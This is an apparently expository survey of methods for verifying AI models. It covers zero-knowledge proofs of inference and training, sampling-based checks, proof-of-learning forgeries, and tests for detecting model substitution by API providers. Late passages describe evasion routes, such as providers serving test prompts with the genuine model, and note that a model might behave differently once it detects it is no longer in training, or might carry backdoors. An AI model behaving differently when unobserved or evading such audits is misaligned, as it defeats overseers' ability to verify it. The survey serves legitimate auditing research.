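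Nobody has published a proof for a leading developer's current model, and these developers rarely disclose how large their models are. If such a model used 100 billion parameters per token, the 500,000-token benchmark would take about 8 hours on one GPU at FlashProve's batch rate, or 3.6 days at the slowest rate Solberg measured for a mixture of experts. The 8-hour estimate may be more accurate, because Sable's slow rate comes partly from overhead that does not shrink when a small model uses few of its weights. If the model also wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning per question, the total would rise to between one and eleven weeks of GPU time, and probably more because the texts would be longer. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would still cost only a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, and many GPUs could share the work if each had enough memory.

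Proofs could therefore be practical for an occasional audit, but a provider that proved every answer of a live service would need dozens of times as many GPUs. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the same computation in its own serving software, and about 90 times as long as in a standard fast setup. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal by an independent researcher, puts FlashProve at 71 to 93 times the time a standard system needs to read the prompt.

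### Where the time goes

AI chips multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers very quickly. A prover works with elements of a finite field, which are about 256 bits wide in systems such as zkLLM, so a single multiplication takes many machine operations. Xia and colleagues note that until very recently provers did not use the chips' fastest circuits. Sable uses a 31-bit prime, which fits in one machine word. But sums inside a large model come close to that prime and could wrap round, so the prover must also show at every step that they did not.

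The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, and these take up far more space than the model. For one sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, Sable commits to about 600 billion values and makes 720 billion table lookups. The full record would fill several terabytes, so Sable saves only the values passed between layers and recomputes the rest as needed. Generating the proof still takes 72 gigabytes of GPU memory and 175 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

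Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that the part of proving that takes the most work varies with the proof system and the length of the text. In their tests on low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to a fixed model, the work of opening the commitments to the fixed weights hardly changed between 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values kept growing. The weights therefore account for a larger share of the work when the text is short. Committing to data is slow in itself. They cite one hash-based scheme that took 463 seconds on a server processor to commit to and prove a polynomial with 268 million coefficients, about a gigabyte of data.

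In long texts, the softmax in the attention layers becomes the main problem. At every position, attention compares the current token with itself and each earlier token, and in Sable each comparison adds a committed probability and a table lookup. A text of 4,096 tokens needs 8.4 million comparisons per attention head, and one of 16,384 tokens needs 134 million. Qwen2.5-32B has 40 heads in each of its 64 layers, so attention accounts for about a fifth of the lookups in the proof for the shorter text and nearly half in the proof for the longer one.

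A faster chip for one operation may not speed up the whole proof much. Xia and colleagues cite studies in which speeding up one part of a GPU prover only moved the bottleneck to another part. A proof can also be impossible to run without enough memory. A fine-tuning proof for a model with 13 billion parameters did not fit on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory but ran on one with 80.

### What provable arithmetic does to accuracy

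Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) found in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* that proving could take more than 1,200 times as long if the developer did not first convert the model to integers and lookup tables. They simulated many combinations of precision on nine language models and measured selected ones with a modified DeepProve.

Coarse rounding of the weights reduced model quality much less than coarse rounding of the activations, the values computed as the network runs. In several large models, much of the loss came from a single table for the inverse square root in RMSNorm, a step that rescales the activations. Making only that table more precise restored almost all of the original quality. Yoon and colleagues also found that using fewer bits did not shorten proofs in proportion, so a developer who copies a quantization recipe designed for fast serving may lose accuracy without making proofs much shorter.

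Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8 percent on MMLU and 88.0 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original 16-bit model scored 83.2 and 88.6 percent. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3 percent higher than the original's. A common 8-bit format used in live services raised perplexity by only 0.7 percent. Solberg traced about a third of the loss to the 8-bit numbers used in attention. Storing them with 12 bits would recover that third but increase proving time by an estimated 30 percent for 4,096 tokens and 68 percent for 16,384.

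A model's behaviour can change even when its average score falls only slightly. On GSM8K, the integer version of another model, Qwen3-32B, scored only 1.7 points lower than the original, but it began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a rambling step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. An evaluator interested in how a model reasons, or how readily it refuses, would want to test the integer version directly.

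### A proof about a rounded copy

As with the rounded models that South and colleagues certified, a proof about the integer version does not cover a live service that runs the 16-bit original. The mismatch matters more for single answers than for benchmark scores. On ordinary text, the top choice of Sable's integer Qwen2.5-32B differed from the original's at 13.7 percent of positions. FlashProve's integer model differs from its 16-bit original at 6.8 or 9.4 percent of positions, depending on the text. At Sable's rate, if the differences occurred independently, the two models would agree on all 100 tokens of a short reply about once in 2.5 million attempts. They would agree more often on predictable text, but an honest provider serving the 16-bit model could still seldom prove its replies.

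A prover also cannot simply switch to floating-point numbers, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4 at each step and rounds it to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs change the order of such sums depending on how many users they are serving. A tiny difference can change which word the model chooses, and that affects every later word.

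Solberg addresses this with bit-exact inference. The provider serves the integer model itself, which fixes every rounding step, so there is only one correct result. A number supplied by the client also fixes the random choice of words, so the provider cannot resample until it gets an output it prefers. Sable's serving software generates text as fast as a standard 8-bit setup for one user and 79 percent as fast for 32 users. It is slower at reading prompts. The provider would therefore give up some speed and accuracy for all its users, even if only one of them needed a proof.

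Song proposes leaving the service unchanged and tolerating rounding errors. The provider records the floating-point values as the model runs, then proves that a random sample of operations was correct. Each sampled operation is recalculated from its recorded inputs and may differ only by the error that operation alone could cause, so errors do not build up from layer to layer. With the default settings, however, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation, or half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. One proof with a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has yet to show that the newest version of the prover is fully zero-knowledge.

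### Opening a few random paths

Sampling can also make ordinary proofs faster. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a prover that commits to every stage of a computation and then proves only a few, picked at random. For TinyLlama, a small open model, and a text of at most eight tokens, proving all 47 stages took 1,256 seconds. Proving five random stages and the two at the ends took 277 seconds, 22 percent as long. However, this would catch a single false stage only 11 percent of the time. If the provider cheated in the same way on 20 answers, the chance of catching it at least once would be about 90 percent.

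Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, go further and do without a proof of the arithmetic. The provider commits in advance to the model's weights. For each query it runs the model and commits to the output of every neuron with a Merkle tree, the structure that transparency logs use. The client picks a random neuron in the final layer, and the provider reveals that neuron's value $a_j$, the values $a_i$ of all the neurons that feed into it and the weights $w_{ij}$ that connect them. The client then checks that

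$$a_j=\phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is the neuron's activation function. Next it picks one of the feeding neurons at random, repeats the check there, and continues back to the input, which it already knows.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking isolated neurons, but in their experiments the signs of a substituted model appeared mostly in the late layers, so a random check of earlier layers would usually miss the substitution. Following a path from the output back to the input avoids this weakness. Proving takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for full cryptographic systems.

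The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. The client can expect to notice if the provider used a model that behaves very differently from the promised one, but has no assurance that every step was correct. The guarantee also relies on experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, whereas full proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions. In those experiments, substituted models with very different behaviour never passed, and several attempts to forge a convincing record failed, though a cleverer forger might succeed. A lightly fine-tuned copy that had lost its refusals but otherwise behaved like the original would be a harder test and matters more for safety.

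The method also reveals weights. In a layer of 4,096 neurons with 4,096 inputs each, checking one neuron reveals 4,096 of the layer's 16.8 million weights. If each check picks a neuron uniformly at random, clients who pooled their results would have half of the layer's weights after about 2,800 checks. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol is not zero-knowledge. They discuss ways to add secrecy and expect that the protocol would still be much faster than full proofs.

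## Proofs of training, from Proof-of-Learning to zkLLMPoT

A proof of inference starts from weights that are already fixed and does not show how the developer trained them. Many public claims are about training. For example, a company may say that it kept customer data out of training, removed texts on building weapons, or gave the model safety training before release. A verified training history would let others check such claims, and it would also help auditors plan their tests. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that an auditor who knows the data included texts on writing cyber-exploits knows which abilities to examine first.

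Verifying that a developer left a dangerous dataset out of training is much harder than verifying that a safety step took place. The dataset could have gone in at any point, so the developer has to account for the entire run rather than just the stretch containing the safety step.

Training is a long chain of small updates. In its simplest form, each update is

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,\nabla L(W_t,B_t),$$

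where $W_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the batch of examples used next, $L$ for the loss (a measure of the model's error on that batch) and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Anyone who has $W_t$, the batch and the settings can repeat the step and compare the result with the developer's $W_{t+1}$.

### Saved checkpoints and spot checks

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a protocol. The protocol was meant to let the true owner of a stolen model, but not the thief, show that they had trained it.

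During training, the developer saves the weights every $k$ steps, along with the list of examples used at each step, hashes of those examples and the training settings. The developer encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it. The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random. For each pass through the data, it then reruns the few intervals between checkpoints in which the weights moved furthest. It accepts an interval if its resulting weights are within a distance $\delta$ of the developer's. Jia and colleagues chose the largest movements because honest updates tend to be small, whereas someone who invents part of a training history usually needs a large update to bridge a gap.

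The verifier needs the tolerance $\delta$ because two honest training runs do not give identical weights. The rounding differences that complicate proofs of inference also occur in training, where they accumulate over a run. Jia and colleagues measured this on a small image classifier, ResNet-20. When they repeated a whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches in the same order, the final weights were 0.955 times as far from the original run's weights as those of an independently trained model. When they restarted from the developer's weights at every step, the largest error was about a thousandth of that distance. A verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training, and the developer has to save enough checkpoints to make that possible.

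Many models start from someone else's trained weights. For these, Jia and colleagues require a chain of trust, in which each starting model has its own verified training record, going back to random weights. Their test for a random start rejected ResNet-20's weights after an average of seven updates, when the model was hardly better than guessing.

Later researchers nevertheless forged records that would pass verification, according to Choi and colleagues and to Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). One weakness is the verifier's tolerance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that the verifier reduces a comparison of millions of weights to a single distance, so more than one checkpoint can fall within the threshold. An accepted record is therefore evidence that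 a plausible training path leads to the weights, which is weaker than evidence that the developer took that path.

Jia and colleagues aimed to make forging a proof take at least as much computation as training, which is enough to deter a thief who wants to avoid that work. It is not enough for claims about training data, because a developer who wants to conceal what it trained on has already done the training and might willingly spend as much computation again on a clean-looking record. Choi and colleagues therefore require protection against any forger with a feasible amount of computing power, however much the original run used.

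*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would supply training data. The trust would want to verify that a developer had used only its data, since a developer could train on a private collection first. The paper suggests using Proof-of-Learning for this check, but predicts that developers would hesitate to hand over records that contain their weights.

Proof-of-Learning also exposes training data. Jia and colleagues let a developer with private data publish only hashes at first, then reveal the examples used in the stretches of training that the verifier picks. If the verifier checks a fraction $q$ of each pass and the run makes $E$ passes, the expected share of the dataset revealed is $1-(1-q)^E$ by their formula. Checking 1 percent of each pass in a run of 200 passes, the length of their experiments, would reveal about 87 percent of the data. For a language model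 trained for a single pass, the same rate of checking would reveal 1 percent.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues keep the saved checkpoints but add two defences. The developer gives the verifier a full transcript containing the training data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier must then establish that the checkpoints came from training on this data (faithfulness) and that the developer could not have found another dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training (uniqueness).

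For uniqueness they take away the developer's freedom to choose where training starts and in what order the examples come. Both must follow from a seed

$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\cdots\circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $d_1,\dots,d_a$ are the training examples, $\circ$ joins strings together and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a short number that lets the developer run more than one experiment. Changing one letter in one document gives an unrelated seed, and with it new starting weights and a new order. Suppose a developer trains on forbidden texts and afterwards writes up a version of the dataset without them. The cleaned dataset implies a different order, and the checkpoints will not fit it.

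To see whether checkpoints fit an order, the verifier uses the fact that a model remembers best what it has just read. Choi and colleagues define the memorization of an example $d$ at checkpoint $W$ as

$$\mathcal{M}(d,W)=\big(\text{average loss on unseen examples}\big)-\big(\text{loss on } d\big).$$

If the model's loss averages 3.2 on unseen text and is 3.0 on a particular document, the document's memorization is 0.2. In their experiments, memorization jumped, on average, at the first checkpoint after the model had read the document and then faded. They found this pattern in GPT-2 and in the open Pythia models, where it was clearer with a billion parameters than with 70 million. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

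The same effect gives an upper limit on how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. The verifier finds the range that contains the 10 percent of unseen examples whose memorization rose least between two checkpoints. Few of the examples that the model trained on should fall in that range, while about 10 percent of skipped examples will. If 4 percent of the claimed examples fall there, the developer can have skipped at most about $4/10$, or 40 percent, of them. The verifier needs to test only a small sample. With 1 percent of the data, Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks use 1.3 percent as much computing power as training, not counting any stretches of training that the verifier repeats.

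These tests caught a transcript spliced together from two runs and another in which a gap had been filled with invented checkpoints. They also distinguished runs that had skipped 5 percent of the data from honest ones. Secret additions are harder to detect, because the verifier cannot measure whether a model has memorized texts the verifier doesn't have. The only traces are an unusually large change in the weights and a mismatch when the verifier repeats that stretch of training. Choi and colleagues could see both when they added code from GitHub to one of the 18 stretches of a GPT-2 run. The code made up 5 percent of that stretch, about 25 million tokens, or some 250 novels. A collection of dangerous laboratory instructions could be far smaller, and they concede that the tests would miss a modest addition to a few stretches, as well as copyright violations and inserted backdoors (hidden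 responses to a secret trigger).

So the method is weakest at showing that a developer excluded a small, dangerous dataset, which might be the claim a regulator cares about most. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. Those attempts don't exist until training is under way, so nobody can hash them in advance to fix their order. Since developers often use reinforcement learning for safety training, the method may be unable to confirm that training too.

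Choi and colleagues present their tests as a first proposal, without a proof of security, and assume that the developer trusts the verifier with everything. They suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that the verifier would hold only hashes outside the cluster.

### Repeating the run exactly

In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, an auditor repeats the whole training run instead of sampling from it, and expects exactly the same weights. They call the scheme optimistic because the client accepts the developer's work unless someone challenges it. Their example is an education company that pays a provider to fine-tune a language model and later suspects that the provider inserted misinformation or cut the training short.

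Both the provider and the auditor hash their checkpoints and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. If the two final values match, the training was as agreed. If they differ, the parties find the first disagreement by comparing the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains the divergence, and so on. This takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge without the resources to repeat the training can then rerun only the disputed stretch to find out who cheated, which also protects the provider from a false accusation.

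The search is useless if honest runs diverge, as they did for Jia and colleagues. To prevent this even between different GPU models, Srivastava and colleagues compute with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after every layer, which removes differences in the last few digits in nearly every case.

Rounding fails when a value lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. If values are rounded to whole numbers, for example, the provider's chip might get 7.4999 and round to 7 while the auditor's chip gets 7.5001 and rounds to 8, and the runs diverge from then on. The provider therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds the same way. The log must leave out values that are already close to a whole number. If the provider got 7.0001 and logged "down", an auditor with 6.9999 would round down to 6, although both would have reached 7 without the log.

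With this log, ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, with 117 million, came out identical on three types of Nvidia GPU. Training took the provider 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the log takes up about 20 megabytes per step, so one pass through the Shakespeare training corpus of about 1.1 million tokens would fill about 43 gigabytes. The auditor needed only about 20 of the logged decisions at each step, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

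A dishonest provider who knew the auditor's GPU could choose how to round the ambiguous values to steer training towards a model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the provider little influence over the result, because the auditor makes so few corrections. That argument is weaker over a full run, where 20 choices at each of 2,000 steps add up to 40,000. Their better argument is that every model the provider could reach this way was trained with the agreed data and settings, and that rounding moved the weights much less than changing the order of the examples did. A client who would accept any random order has little reason to object.

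A single honest auditor is enough to expose cheating, but every auditor has to receive the data, the settings and, for fine-tuning, the original weights. Developers of closed models can therefore use the scheme only with auditors they trust. Choi and colleagues note that a government repeating every run would need as much computing power as all the developers together. Srivastava and colleagues have not yet adapted the method to training spread over many machines, which is how companies train large models.

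### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove the need for a trusted auditor. The developer commits to the data and the weights, then proves that each update follows from the previous one. Multi-party computation could in principle do the same, but it would be expensive. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) estimate that training even an eight-layer image network this way, with protection against cheating participants, might take 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in network charges.

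The first practical proofs covered only logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input feature. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) spent nearly an hour on data-dependent preparation, then just under ten minutes on proving. The verifier's part took about half a minute. Srivastava and colleagues describe the task as one pass through 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, and report that the same training took seven seconds with their own method.

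Waiwitlikhit and colleagues moved on to neural networks with ZKAudit, which has two stages. In the first, the developer publishes a commitment to each training example, uses public random numbers to fix their order, and proves every update, starting from random weights or a public model. The developer then commits to the final weights. In the second stage, anyone can propose a function $F(\text{data},\text{weights})$, and the developer computes its output and proves it correct for the same hidden data and weights. $F$ might count how many training examples match a list of copyrighted works, or check whether a social network's recommender system suppresses certain posts.

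This is better than sampling for checking that a dangerous dataset was excluded, because the proof covers every example in the recorded run. The hard part is now designing $F$. A function that checks for exact copies of banned documents will miss a paraphrase, and one that checks for dangerous content needs a classifier, which makes mistakes and has to run inside the proof on every document.

Training also needs finer arithmetic than answering does. An update is often a small fraction of one unit in the integers that a prover uses, and an update that always rounds down to zero teaches the model nothing. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore prove division with rounding to the nearest integer. To show that $b$ is the rounded value of $a/c$, the developer supplies a remainder $r$ such that

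$$2a+c=2c\cdot b+r,\qquad 0\le r<2c.$$

With $a=7$ and $c=4$, the true quotient is 1.75. The equation holds for $b=2$ and $r=2$, while plain integer division would give 1. Rounding instead of truncating raised accuracy by up to 11 percent on its own. Extra precision slows proving, however. Proving one update of a MobileNet v2 classifier on a single image took 47 seconds at the lowest precision setting, and the time nearly doubled with each added binary digit, reaching 328 seconds at the highest. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that an audit costs as little as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

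*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system whose final proof does not grow with the number of training steps. It uses incrementally verifiable computation, in which the proof for each step also confirms the proof for the step before. The verifier needs only the final proof, which is 1.6 megabytes and takes about 0.13 seconds to check. The developer still has to prove every step. For VGG-11, an image network with about 10 million parameters in the version tested, proving one training iteration takes about 15 minutes. An earlier version of Kaizen took 22 minutes for a batch of 16 images.

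At 15 minutes each, 10,000 iterations would take

$$10{,}000\times15\text{ minutes}=150{,}000\text{ minutes}\approx104\text{ days}.$$

With 16 images per batch, that is just over three passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. Srivastava and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 for 100 passes, which would take nearly nine years to prove at the same rate. A leading language model has thousands of times more parameters than the networks in these experiments and is trained on trillions of tokens.

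Two approaches avoid much of this computation but give up some generality. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving only that the finished weights are close to the best possible ones for the committed data, regardless of how training reached them. This suits problems such as regularized logistic regression, which has a single best answer that a verifier can recognise, but nobody knows how to recognise such a point for a large neural network. The other approach is to test the finished model and prove the result.

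### zkLLMPoT: commit first, then test

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, chose to prove a test result in the system they published in October 2026. The name is short for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models. It has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a loss function and the range of values it will accept. The developer builds the equations for the model's design and that loss.
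2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks the test sequences and sends them.
4. The developer runs the model on them, commits to the intermediate values and the resulting loss, and proves that the committed weights give this loss.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the loss is within the range.

The order of the second and third steps is the most valuable part of the design. It prevents the developer from training the committed model on the sequences, and it defeats the attack by Luck and colleagues, which requires knowing the test set in advance. This order does not depend on the rest of the system, so an auditor could demand it with any of the faster provers for language models.

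A developer whose model fails can still commit to a slightly different one and ask for new sequences, and after enough tries a model may pass by luck. An auditor would therefore need to publish every commitment it received, including those for models that failed.

The usual loss measures how surprised the model is by a text:

$$L=-\sum_i m_{i+1}\,\log p(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the mask $m$ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the others. If three counted tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the loss is $0.69+1.39+2.08=4.16$. Dividing by three and taking the exponential gives a perplexity of 4, which means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

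Other texts allow other audits. A developer can prove that fine-tuning on medical papers lowered the loss on new medical papers by comparing the committed model with a committed earlier one. For a sense of scale, Liang and colleagues cite a study in which the average loss on biomedical text fell from 1.32 to 0.99. The difference in loss between texts about two groups can serve as a measure of fairness. An unusually low loss on a document suggests that the model memorized it, which helps in checking whether data was excluded from training, but a high loss would not show that the document was absent. The same check can reduce the developer's privacy, because an auditor who chooses sequences carefully can learn something about the training data from the loss alone.

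For safety, Liang and colleagues suggest measuring the loss on refusals. The auditor would supply a harmful request followed by a sample refusal, and mask the request so that only the refusal counts toward the loss. A low loss means that the committed model assigns high probability to the tokens of that refusal, but it does not show how often the model would refuse. Suppose the refusal is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9. The perplexity is only 1.11, yet the model would write that exact refusal about 12 percent of the time ($0.9^{20}$). Otherwise it might refuse in other words or comply, and the loss does not distinguish the two. To find out what the model does, an auditor has to look at answers it has generated.

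### What Liang and colleagues measured

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds on an Nvidia A100 for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. Proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Verification takes less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes.

These times exclude the commitment to the weights, which took 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. At the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, committing to a 13-billion-parameter model would take roughly half an hour. The developer commits only once for each set of weights, so this time matters little if many audits follow.

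The proving times are also sums of separate measurements. Liang and colleagues timed a language model's main operations one at a time, on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, and weighted each result by how often each model uses that operation. They interpolated some of the timings from measurements at other sizes. They say their prototype can join the operations into a single proof and hide the weights, but they report no proof of the loss of an actual trained model. The figures are best read as an estimate for the operations they covered, and a complete run could well take longer.

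Proving a 512-token sequence for a 13-billion-parameter model takes 131 seconds, or about 20 picoseconds per parameter per token by Solberg's measure. That is somewhat faster than the 30 picoseconds of zkLLM, whose GPU code Liang and colleagues reuse, but about 35 times slower than Anthropic's FlashProve on a large batch. An audit with 500 sequences of this length, proved one after another, would take about 18 hours. As with most of these systems, the proof covers a copy of the model rounded to integers.

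Liang and colleagues compare their times with those of earlier proofs of training and conclude that theirs is more efficient. The systems in that comparison prove different things:

| System | What one proof covers | Model | Commitment to weights | Proving | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | One pass of training | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | 3,690 s | 600 s | 30 s |
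| ZKAudit | One update | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million | Included in proving | 328 s | 0.01 s |
| Kaizen | One update | VGG-11, 10.1 million | 218 s | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| Confidential-DPproof | One training run | Logistic regression, 41,000 | Included in proving | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| zkLLMPoT | One test on 512 tokens | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion | 138–206 s | 41–59 s | Under 0.5 s |
| zkLLMPoT | One test on 512 tokens | Language model, 13 billion | About 30 minutes | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

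Despite its name, zkLLMPoT belongs to what Peng and colleagues call verifiable testing, not verifiable training. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not cover the updates that produced the weights. The proof would be just as valid if a developer had trained on stolen data, skipped the safety step or copied the model from a rival, as long as the loss fell within the range.

Such a test cannot replace Confidential-DPproof, which proves that a developer trained with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to each update so that no single person's record has much influence on the model. The guarantee depends on the training procedure, and an auditor could not confirm that the noise was added by querying the finished weights, however many queries they made. The developer therefore has to prove the training itself, which currently takes about 100 hours for a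 tiny model and requires the auditor to stay online throughout.

As with other proofs of a score, the developer sees the test sequences, so each set is useful for only one commitment. This is acceptable for an auditor with a large supply of ordinary text. An auditor with a few hundred carefully written questions about biological weapons would be revealing them to the developer, and would do better to use an enclave.

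### What a perfect history leaves open

Even if proofs became efficient enough for a developer to prove every update of a leading model, outsiders would know that a certain procedure had turned certain committed data into certain weights, but little about the data itself. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZKAudit does not protect against poisoned data, meaning examples manipulated to plant a behaviour in the model. Labels can also be wrong because whoever assigned them was careless or dishonest. A developer might prove that it fine-tuned on 50,000 examples marked "safe refusal", but the proof would not show whether those labels were correct. Checking them would require reading the examples, which are secret and would be too numerous to read anyway.

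A developer may also train the model outside the recorded run. Fine-tuning after the proof is published is fairly easy to guard against, because an enclave or a proof of inference tied to the published commitment would reveal the change. Undeclared training before the run is harder to rule out. Starting from random weights, or requiring a chain of trust for the starting model, handles the obvious case, but developers also train on text generated by other models. A model that never trained on forbidden documents can still learn from them indirectly, through text generated by a model that did, so a complete chain of trust would have to include every model that contributed text.

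The last gap would remain even with honest data and a complete record. Training adjusts the weights until the model does well on the training examples, but models that do equally well on those examples can behave differently on other inputs. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests in English may answer them in another language, and one that has learned to behave well in settings that resemble training may behave differently when it detects that it is no longer in training. The developer may not have intended any of this or know about it. An auditor can use a verified history to confirm that a safety step took place and which data it used, but has to test the model to find out whether the step worked.

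## Checking a live service by testing and recomputation

Most people who use a language model send text to an API, the interface through which programs query the model, and get back text without an enclave's receipt or a proof. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether these customers could detect that the provider had replaced the advertised model. A provider might save money by serving a smaller model from the same family, a different model or a quantized copy, and could do so for only some requests.

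Almost every test they tried compares the live answers with a reference. Anyone can produce a reference for an open model such as Llama by running it. For a closed model, an outsider would need answers from the audited weights. An auditor could collect these answers during the audit and keep them for later comparisons.

### What the answers reveal

Models write in recognisably different styles. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier study whose classifiers identified which model wrote a text about 98 percent of the time for different models, and about 80 percent of the time for larger and smaller models in one series. Cai and colleagues then used the same method to try to tell four open models from their 8-bit copies, with 10,000 training texts from each version. Accuracy stayed between 48 and 52 percent, no better than guessing.

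Asking a model to identify itself is not much more reliable. In the study, the models' answers usually identified their family and developer, but less than 5 percent of answers to direct questions about size or precision were correct. A provider can also change the answer by writing in the system prompt that the model is Llama.

Benchmarks detect a much weaker substitute but not a close copy. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU at full precision and 77.8 percent at 8 bits. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit copy scored higher than the full-precision model, 33.2 percent to 29.6 percent. A provider that recognises benchmark questions can send them to the real model. It can also keep secret its temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and blame a low score on that.

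### Model equality testing

The strongest of the tests that need only text comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. They ask whether two collections of replies, one from the reference and one from the API, could have come from the same distribution. Their measure of similarity, $k$, counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. The distance between the two sources is then

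$$D=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are reference replies and $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the API. Suppose two reference replies agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two API replies also agree at 12, and one of each agree at only 9. Then $D=12+12-18=6$. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles all the replies into two random piles many times and counts how often the piles are at least 6 apart.

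Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with about ten replies to each, and set the false-alarm rate at 5 percent. The test detected quantized and watermarked versions of five models with a median probability of 77.4 percent. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This helps safety auditors because a short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

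In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta published, and Perplexity's failed every test. Some were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have been. The test does not identify the cause, which could be a deliberate swap, undisclosed quantization or a software bug. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services all passed.

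Cai and colleagues had less success with the same test. It detected swaps to 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time and usually close to 5 percent, the rate expected from false alarms alone. Gao and colleagues had reported good results for 8-bit copies, although both studies used 25 Wikipedia prompts and replies of up to 50 tokens. The studies set different significance thresholds, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

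Mixing replies from the two models makes detection much harder. When only 20 percent of the replies came from the 8-bit copy, the test failed even for the larger models it had worked on before. This happens because the distance in the formula shrinks from $D$ to $q^2D$ when a fraction $q$ of replies come from the substitute. At 20 percent, the distance of 6 in the example becomes 0.24, and the tester needs about 25 times as many replies for the same chance of success. At 1 percent, the tester would need about 10,000 times as many. Cai and colleagues also point out that a provider could watch for the test's repeated prompts and answer them with the advertised model.

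Resellers of closed models are easier to test, because the developer's official API can supply the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three resellers and found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 from one of them differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. It cautions that passing does not certify faithful service, since the test covers only the sampled prompts. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that also estimates the share of requests a reseller diverts to another model, along with a benchmark of 16 models from 10 families. Neither study's comparison can show whether the official API itself serves the audited model.

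Cai and colleagues found that log-probabilities, the model's scores for the tokens it considered, provided a stronger signal than text. In March 2025, however, OpenAI's API returned them for only the top 20 tokens, and Anthropic's returned none. A tester also needs the weights to calculate the expected scores, and anyone with the weights can check individual answers directly.

### Rerunning an answer

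In recomputation, a trusted party that holds the weights reruns a request and compares the result with the provider's. The two results seldom match exactly, even when the software always picks the most likely token. Cai and colleagues obtained 100 replies from commercial services with this setting, and none matched the output of their own copy of the model. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical runs of a model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different replies.

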